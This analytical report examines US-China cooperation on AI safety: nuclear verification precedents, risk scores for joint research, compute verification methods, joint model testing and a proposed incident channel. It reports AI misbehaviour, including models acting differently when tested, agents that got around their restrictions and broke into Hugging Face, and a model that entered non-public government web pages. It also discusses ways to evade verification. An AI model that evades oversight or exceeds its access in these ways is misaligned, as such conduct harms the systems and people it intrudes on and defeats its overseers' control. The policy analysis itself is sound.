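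The two governments also disagreed about how to measure future explosions. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the size of the explosion. The Soviet Union preferred seismic instruments, which work from many miles away. In December 1987 they agreed to try both methods on explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*.

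Scientists from both countries measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. CORRTEX put the American explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant seismic instruments had measured 140 kilotons, which was within the limit. The result embarrassed the Americans but did not discredit CORRTEX, because the reading was within the method's margin of error. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, close to the on-site measurement.

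Each side let foreign weapons scientists and their equipment into one of its most secret places. They also finally exchanged the test-site data, including the sizes of five earlier Soviet explosions, but did not have to show each other how their bombs worked. In return, the United States got Soviet acceptance of CORRTEX and the data it needed to correct its estimates. The Soviet Union was judged more fairly, as the Bush administration's 1990 compliance report no longer called violations "likely". Under the final rules, inspectors could use both methods on tests with a planned size above 50 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017). The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990.

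Participants valued the personal contact most. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, called the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists the main result, in a remark on the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* page. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet participant, recalled that both sides built trust step by step. But the experiment took place because relations had improved after Gorbachev came to power. It probably strengthened trust that political leaders had already begun to build, so it is weak evidence that joint research can create trust while leaders remain hostile.

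van der Vink and Paine are more critical. They argue that seismic methods were already good enough, and that American officials used the dispute to delay a complete ban on testing. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it requires a hole next to the bomb, so it could never catch a secret test. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site in 1986 and later sued the American government for test data, so he was hardly neutral. But a former Reagan defence official wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. The White House (1988) also said on the day of the Nevada explosion that the United States "must continue to test". Joint technical work on AI could be misused in the same way, if governments kept studying how to check a limit that neither intended to accept.

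### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The Cold War cases show that rivals can share a safety device without sharing the weapon, and can check each other's claims without revealing designs. They also show that a technical misreading can damage relations for years when neither side has the data to correct it.

The danger of an AI model is much harder to measure than the size of a nuclear test. A large nuclear test causes tremors that other countries can detect, and both superpowers measured explosions in kilotons. There is no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model, and a company can keep a powerful model to itself for months. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An AI version of the Joint Verification Experiment would first have to establish what to measure.

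The 1974 limit also required little sacrifice. Timerbaev writes that the United States and the Soviet Union had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads by then. The limit did not take effect until 1976, and van der Vink and Paine point out that this left both sides almost two years to test designs above it. Neither the United States nor China has finished developing AI, and both expect large economic gains from it, so they would give up far more by limiting frontier development. A sixteen-year gap between signature and ratification would also be far too long for a technology that changes within months.

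In one respect, AI may give governments a stronger reason to cooperate than nuclear weapons do. A nuclear war usually requires someone to decide to attack, but an AI system could escape control even if every government wanted to prevent it. Roussel and colleagues argue that an uncontrolled AI system, unlike a nuclear weapon, would threaten its developer as much as its rival, but they overstate the contrast, since retaliation makes nuclear war ruinous for the attacker too. However, governments can more easily doubt the danger of AI, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, while the world saw what nuclear weapons do in 1945.

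China's position also differs from the Soviet Union's. The Soviet scientists of 1988 met the Americans as near equals in weapons design. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time of the joint experiment, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that China was "a latecomer in all and eager to learn" in its nuclear cooperation with the United States after the 1970s. Contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid American accusations of espionage. In AI, China is behind the United States in computing power but close in the quality of its models. Chinese scientists therefore have more to offer than they did in nuclear science, and American officials have more reason to worry about what those scientists might learn.

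## Which safety research rivals can share

American officials who worry about what Chinese scientists might learn from joint research could still allow some of it, because the risk depends on the subject. In April 2025, Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of rivals working together on four areas of technical AI safety. They judged verification and shared protocols less risky than infrastructure or evaluations. The 22 researchers include Bengio and two people from the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, but nobody from a Chinese institution. A Chinese team might have given more weight to other dangers, such as hidden functions in American chips.

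### Four risks of joint research

Universities and companies already screen foreign partners by checking names against sanctions lists, looking for military links and consulting lists of export-controlled goods. These checks rarely cover what is specific to a technology, so Bucknall and colleagues add four risks that matter for AI safety.

Joint safety research might advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, because it can make AI systems more capable as a side effect, known as a capability externality. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people mark which of a model's answers they prefer and developers train the model to produce more answers of that kind. This method can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following instructions in general. In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the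 answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. If two rivals had developed the method together as a safety project, they would also have improved everybody's chatbots.

The work might also help the rival more than the country doing it, which mainly worries the country in the lead. Evaluators use prompting techniques to find out the most a model can do. One technique, telling the model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A country that shares its best prompting techniques may help its rival catch up.

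Joint work can expose sensitive information about subjects other than AI, most clearly in tests for knowledge of biological or chemical weapons. To write a good test, specialists must know which steps in making a weapon would stop a novice, and the right answers to the questions. The questions and marking scheme could therefore teach a foreign partner about weapons or reveal what the other government's experts know. Friendly governments worry about this too. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators explain their methods openly but withhold such data, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

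Finally, a partner may get a chance to do harm. It could hide a backdoor (a means of secret access) in software that both countries will use, or divert shared computers to another purpose.

### How the four areas score

Bucknall and colleagues score each area against each risk:

| Area | Advances dangerous AI worldwide | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
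| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

The scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the differences are small. Verification scores half a step better than evaluations on three of the four risks and the same on the fourth. No area scores above moderate on any risk, and Bucknall and colleagues don't advise rivals to avoid any of the four areas.

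**Verification** here means any technical procedure for confirming a claim about an AI system or its resources, including claims unrelated to a treaty. Partners might develop ways to prove that an auditor reported test results accurately, that a developer used the training data it declared, or that an AI system generated a picture. This work suits cooperation between rivals because it confirms existing claims and seldom improves the system. Partners can also agree beforehand which facts to check, as the members of the Open Skies Treaty agreed on the resolution of their cameras.

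Some risk remains because engineers who design checks for chips may need to know how the chips work, and a partner could plant a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the checks in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

**Protocols** are written procedures and best practices. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about it, on criteria for judging developers' safety plans, or on standards for protecting a model's weights from theft. Bucknall and colleagues also count joint research reviews, such as the interim Safety Report, as protocols. Protocols get the lowest risk scores because partners write down what both already know and can leave out sensitive subjects. The main danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries.

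**Infrastructure** ranges from software for running tests to a shared computing centre for safety research. Software is fairly safe to share, and Britain and Singapore have each released a testing platform (Inspect and Moonshot, respectively). A computing centre is riskier because researchers could use the same machines to build more capable models. But partners who share machines are more likely to notice what the others do with them.

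**Evaluations** include benchmarks, deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, and trials of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. The risk of sharing them depends heavily on the subject. Rivals could compare how often models produce false or biased statements without revealing much, whereas a joint test of cyberattack skills might expose what each side knows about breaking into computers. A benchmark for a dangerous ability also helps anyone who wants that ability measure their progress.

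### A ranking without benefits

Bucknall and colleagues say they did not investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area. This is a serious gap, because low risk and low benefit can have the same cause. Partners who write a protocol mostly record common knowledge, so they reveal little but may also learn little. A government that relied on the table alone might choose the projects with the least benefit.

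The table scores every risk as moderate or lower, so it rules nothing out, and the choice of joint research has to depend on the benefits. This weakens the case for studying the risks alone, though such a study may still be useful because officials often reject joint research on security grounds before they consider its benefits.

Verification research could also bring large benefits, because it could give a government the evidence of a rival's conduct that it needs before it restrains itself. Protocols for reporting incidents have also become more valuable since September 2026, because an incident channel is of limited use if the United States and China disagree about which incidents are serious.

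Countries can share much of this research without formal cooperation by publishing it. But a government may not trust a verification tool that its rival designed alone, so joint development is more useful for verification tools than for, say, a benchmark for biased answers.

### Checking what a data centre does

Research on verifying AI agreements grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, divide the problem into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of large computing systems are genuine and follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. The paper describes six largely independent ways to get this evidence:

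- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips draw;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

The three methods that rely on people are the closest to ready, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, and many have not yet been built or stress-tested.

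*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but cannot see what the chips are computing.

Researchers have demonstrated one way to check part of that computation. A verifier might want to know whether a text came from the model the operator declared. Rerunning the model is not enough, because chips can round numbers in a different order each time. In one study, 1,000 runs of the same input produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose its most likely word every time.

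*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having both sides use the same random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The verifier feeds the finished text through a trusted copy of the model. For each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the copy calculates a score *z* = *l* + *Tg*, where *l* is the model's preference for the token, *g* is random noise fixed by the seed, and *T* controls how much the noise matters. The model should choose the token with the highest score. The verifier subtracts the score of the operator's reported token from the highest score. The difference is zero if the two sides agree, and usually small if they differ only because of rounding.

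More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish the declared model from a cheaper, compressed version almost perfectly by averaging the differences over 300 tokens. A related method, which compares compressed records of the model's internal activity, needed only two tokens. The researchers have released the code, and anyone can already use the method to check companies that run open-weight models.

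Checking compliance with a treaty would be harder. The verifier needs a trusted copy of the model, which a company with a secret model will not give to a foreign government. In the experiments, small changes were also harder to detect when the two sides used different chips. The experiments mainly covered faults such as compression and wrong settings, but a state could try much harder to deceive the verifier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

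A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof would keep the model secret. It proves that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private data. But one system took 803 seconds to prove a single step of a fairly small language model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

Rules about research would be even harder to verify than rules about the size of a training run. Companies already use classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to detect forbidden uses of their models. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), it should be fairly easy to add AI research to the forbidden uses, but very hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifiers check every use.

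### Finding hidden chips

A violation could take place elsewhere even if every monitored data centre followed the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying agreements and found that they focus more on monitored sites than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to control known sites, by cutting the power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track, since only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. The weak point is existing chips that a country has hidden, and the problem gets worse as fewer chips are needed for a violation.

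The research group Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, and it has located the buildings that hold 15% of them. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably find more. It has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

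Whether that is good enough depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ training operations. If each hidden chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, the time needed to reach a limit is the limit divided by the number of chips times that rate:

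| Hidden chips | 10²¹ operations | 10²³ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |

A site with 1,000 chips, about a tenth the size that satellites reliably find, could therefore reach even the highest of these limits within a year. Nobody could enforce the lowest limit by searching for buildings. A limit of 10²⁷ would be much easier to enforce, because 10,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years to reach it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a limit that is both safe and enforceable today may not remain so for long.

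### Whether verification reveals secrets

A government may fear that inspectors who check its AI work could also steal it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed technical reply. It proposes a device on every cable connecting a data centre to the outside world. The device calculates a hash of all the data that passes through, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.

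Inspectors can later pick some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers rerun the declared work and check that it gives the same result. The inspectors learn whether the check succeeded but do not see the data.

Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, they have a 96% chance of detecting an operator who falsifies one record in 1,000. If the operator falsifies only one in 10,000, the chance falls to 27%, and inspectors would need about 32,000 checks to get back to 96%.

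The design also partly addresses the fear of backdoors. Simple optical splitters let the operator see everything that goes to the inspectors, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. The device also alters the timing of messages and some of their technical labels, where an operator could otherwise hide information.

Nobody has built this device yet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which either government could easily afford. But the device would mainly stop an operator from sending out the results of secret work, not from doing it. Someone would also have to watch the building for extra cables and hidden transmitters, and would learn something about its layout and security. The objection about secrets is therefore weaker for models and data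 than for the buildings that house them.

Joint research on verification reveals less than carrying out verification. American and Chinese engineers could test a verification device on an open-weight model in a neutral laboratory without letting each other into a working data centre. The favourable scores from Bucknall and colleagues apply to this kind of research, so they are not evidence that either government would accept inspections.

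If verification tools worked, governments could use them without creating an international police force. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement under which states add verification devices to many of their own AI chips. The devices would verify compliance but not enforce it. A state that stopped proving its compliance would expect the others to retaliate, probably by no longer complying themselves.

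### Joint tests by the AI safety institutes

Governments have more experience with joint evaluations than with verification, but only among partners on fairly good terms. Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

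*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot that the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran in October and November 2024. All three gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. The teams then shared their code and records, and found that they had extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on its reasoning. After they corrected for these differences, the score in Singapore's test was 96.2%. In a reading test, the model scored over nine points higher for the American team than for the British, partly because the Americans had put more work into their prompts.

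Between rivals, such a gap in test results for a dangerous ability could look like cheating, as Soviet nuclear tests did when the United States misread them. The three institutes resolved theirs by showing each other exactly how they had tested the model. Rivals would find this harder because good prompting techniques are sensitive, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

In the next exercise, which Singapore led, the institutes tested whether safeguards work equally well in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. The safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, but the results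 were within about 10 to 15% of those in English. In several languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, a model sometimes gave a warning followed by some of the harmful instructions. Most of the results come from a single run with few human reviewers, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

The third exercise, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents. The institutes gave two models simulated tools and tasks involving fraud or sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were innocent but contained a hidden malicious instruction or an easily missed risk. One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%, though results varied by language. An agent could fail without behaving dangerously, by refusing an innocent task or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the innocent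 tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out.

The institutes also used two other models to grade the agents. Depending on the language, these grades differed from those of human reviewers in 15 to 41% of cases, and they were usually too lenient. Some agents appeared to notice that the test was a simulation. In separate cybersecurity tests, British, European and Australian teams varied the settings and found that changing the prompt or removing a tool made no significant difference. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect, so two countries that use different benchmarks could easily reach different conclusions about the same model.

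In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep useful records. Protocols of this kind score lowest for risk, and because this one is public, Chinese evaluators can use it too.

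### China's absence from the network

China was not a founding member of the network and had still not joined by July 2026. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that individual Chinese experts did join some of the meetings in San Francisco in November 2024. The reason for China's absence is unclear. China had no official counterpart to the institutes at the time, but the organisers may also have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of setting up an institute and then not being invited. The launch of a Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, in February 2025 removed one obstacle but has not led to membership.

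Politics is a more likely reason than secrecy for China staying out of the joint tests. The institutes mostly used public benchmarks, and Chinese researchers can download all the models the institutes have named. NIST (2026) reports that the American institute, CAISI, intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Even American participation is uncertain, since the reports on the second and third exercises do not list the United States as a participant. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* counts nine other members in the third exercise, which would include the United States, but the report on that exercise names only eight.

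The network has found people to test models in Mandarin without China's help, and Australia ran its own Mandarin tests in the second exercise. The network has less access to people who know how Chinese developers build and test their models. A Chinese institute could repeat the multilingual exercise without joining, because the prompts and testing software are public. But if its results differed from the network's, it would have no regular way to find out why, whereas the three institutes in the pilot met every week.

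## Official talks on AI between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024. Since then the two governments have reached two brief understandings on human control of weapons and agreed to set up an incident channel. By mid-November 2026 they had not published any rules for using the channel.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two governments issued no joint statement, and no second round followed under Biden.

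*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the Geneva meeting stalled and recommends delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. Diplomats can state their governments' positions on trade restrictions, but most cannot discuss how to test whether a model is hiding what it can do.

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers the final decision but not the systems that inform it, so AI could still interpret satellite images, report an incoming missile or suggest targets. A leader with only minutes to decide might rely on it heavily. Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing research centre that holds the long-running dialogue with Brookings, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic.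 It wants the two countries to identify red lines that both can accept.

Neither country can verify that the other is keeping to the Lima understanding. Verification matters less here than for most promises, because no leader has an obvious reason to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, Quartz (2026) reported, but they took four months to arrange. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China wanted technical rather than political talks and needed time to decide which ministries would take part.

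Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that China was gaining an advantage in AI, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that believes this will probably send people to listen rather than disclose anything.

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks, and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted the proposal. In an interview summarised in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent described an emergency hotline and said he hoped to start work on protocols for the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors.

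The first Chinese report, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was much shorter. It gave AI one sentence at the end and did not mention an alert system. Four days later, the commerce ministry called the meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, because the foreign ministry had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva.

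Attaching AI to the trade talks has advantages, because the trade negotiators meet often, have direct access to their leaders and had already completed seven rounds. But they are not specialists in AI safety, so the arrangement does not fit well with China's wish for technical talks. A quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt work on AI incidents.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. Each government then published its own list of results. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), AI is the seventh item, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the American version. The two compare as follows, with the positions on global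 governance taken from officials' later remarks:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Global governance | Dialogue must not lead to it | The UN should be its main channel |

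"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use the term, but China's list refers to AI throughout. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, a definition that would exclude every incident so far. The White House presumably did not intend to exclude them, but an official could use the ambiguity as an excuse to avoid making an embarrassing call.

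The two governments disagree more substantially over global governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days after the agreement, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China was willing to continue the exchanges but wanted the UN to be the main channel. He had been asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments can run an incident channel without resolving this disagreement. The disagreement would matter more if they wrote common standards for testing models, since China might want to take the standards to the UN and the United States might refuse.

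The American agenda became more specific in November. In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, according to the same article, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. China's September list includes none of the items Bessent named. Two days after the speech, a China Daily editorial called it contradictory for the United States to promote AI cooperation while restricting technology exports.

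### The exchange due in November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether their officials held the separate exchange promised in the September lists. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and communication about incidents. Before the summit, he said the leaders' meeting would advance the new dialogue, so the governments may regard that meeting as the promised exchange. Two days before the summit, they had not announced a date for any other meeting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, a photo caption in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November.

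Only one specific result became public. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from Bessent, one in which humans must take part in "any military decisions" and another in which AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions".

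These versions have different consequences. Some ship defences can already fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, because the crew would be too slow. A rule about any military decision could forbid this, while a rule about major actions probably would not. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who approves hundreds of computer-generated targets in an hour is involved in each decision but may not have examined any of them.

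The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than the Lima one but is less precise. Decisions to use nuclear weapons are rare and easy to recognise, whereas armed forces make thousands of decisions a day with some help from software. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

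Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked in general terms for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) described the outcome as "minimum guardrails", but the phrase is hard to match to any published commitment.

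Trump and Xi reached an oral understanding on military AI in November, but no details of how the incident channel would work have been made public. They may have made more progress in private. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an incident channel could work

Each government devoted one sentence to the channel in September. Bessent has since said it should let either side warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. The two governments would have to settle at least five matters for the channel to work.

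Bessent first spoke of threats to national security and later of "serious" incidents. Neither phrase gives officials much guidance on which incidents to report. If the threshold is too low, the receiving government will get so many reports that it stops reading them carefully, and if it is too high, officials may have no practice using the channel when they need it.

A more usable rule might apply when an AI system is acting outside its operator's control and the operator cannot rule out effects in the other country. A government could then send a warning before it had proof of damage. The rule would not cover criminals who remain in control of the model they use, so the governments would need a separate rule for the non-state actors who worry Bessent.

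A developer, or the company under attack, will usually notice an AI incident first. Governments can warn each other only about incidents they know of, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies the private sector as a missing element in the plan. Washington's voluntary arrangements for testing models shortly before release would not necessarily help, because an incident can happen months earlier, during training. The alert channel therefore depends on each country requiring companies to report quickly to a national office.

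Neither government has named an office to take the calls. Bessent and He negotiated the arrangement, but a finance ministry is poorly suited to receive a warning about a cyberattack in progress. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so their office hours barely overlap. Each government would need staff, interpreters and technical advisers on duty at all times, and the staff would need permission to reply without waiting for a political decision.

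The caller's first message could be short and still useful. The caller would explain what kind of system is involved, when the problem began, whether the operator has stopped it, which outside systems it may have reached, and how to recognise and block its activity. The caller would not have to share the model's weights or describe how the company trained it.

Some secrets would still be at risk. If an agent has broken in through an unknown software flaw, describing its method would also reveal the flaw to the receiver. The caller could give the affected company a few hours to repair the flaw before sharing the description, but the receiver would be exposed during those hours. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that do not reveal sensitive details.

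The receiver should at least confirm that the message has arrived, warn the operators of systems at risk, and avoid treating the event as a deliberate attack while the facts are unclear. It also has to decide whether to believe the sender, since a government that had launched an attack on purpose could use the channel to blame a runaway agent. Information that helps the receiver stop the activity is therefore more useful than an assurance of good intentions, because the receiver can check whether the information works.

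According to EconoTimes, the American writer Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. LaRoche worries that a technical event could look like an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese institution, gives a similar warning about AI-enabled cyber incidents.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

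The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how much depends on the definition of an incident. About 700 of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in the attack. The attackers and the victim both belonged to American companies, so it is not obvious that Washington would have owed Beijing a warning. Possible rules give different answers:

| Rule for giving a warning | Was a warning due? | Earliest time |
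|---|---|---|
| The incident threatens the other country's national security | Probably not | – |
| AI agents are outside their developer's control | Yes | When OpenAI learned that agents had got around its restrictions |
| Agents are outside control, and effects in the other country are possible | Probably | When OpenAI learned that its agents had entered Hugging Face |
| The incident has caused harm in the other country | Not on the public evidence | – |

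The second rule would have required a warning while the problem was still confined to OpenAI. The warning would have given the Chinese government little it could use except information about an American company's unreleased systems. Few American officials would accept such a rule, and Chinese officials would probably not accept it for a laboratory in Beijing either.

The third rule gives a more sensible result. Developers around the world, including Chinese ones, publish models on Hugging Face. Until investigators established what the agents had reached, nobody could have been sure that the damage was limited to the United States. Chinese users could have learned what to check from a warning at that stage, but a warning after the companies' public announcements would have added very little.

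Even this warning would be delayed, because a company that discovers intruders may not know that they are AI agents, or whose they are. Meanwhile, the developer's government has nothing to report, and the victim's government may suspect a hostile state. A developer can shorten the delay by keeping good records of what its agents do and quickly comparing them with reports of attacks elsewhere.

If the same agents had entered a large Chinese platform, Chinese investigators would have traced the activity to computers run by a leading American AI company, at a time when the two countries were accusing each other of hacking and stealing model outputs. A quick message through the channel, explaining that the agents came from a test and how to block them, could have prevented a serious misjudgement. No such incident has happened yet, but the possibility of one is the strongest argument for the channel.

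Bessent blamed OpenAI's management rather than the agents for the break-in, and said that laboratories must answer for what they do. That is a reasonable position for a regulator, but it might not satisfy a foreign government under attack. The Chinese government would want to know what the United States was doing to stop the agents, whoever was at fault.

A two-country channel would also miss some cases. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. The Australian government needed to know about the incident, but it would not be part of a channel between the United States and China.

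### Crisis lines with Beijing and Moscow

The United States and China have had direct lines before, and their main weakness has been that Beijing does not always answer. The two governments set up a presidential hotline in 1998. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, in what Washington called an accident. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Lim and Kok, and President Clinton did not speak to Jiang Zemin until a week later.

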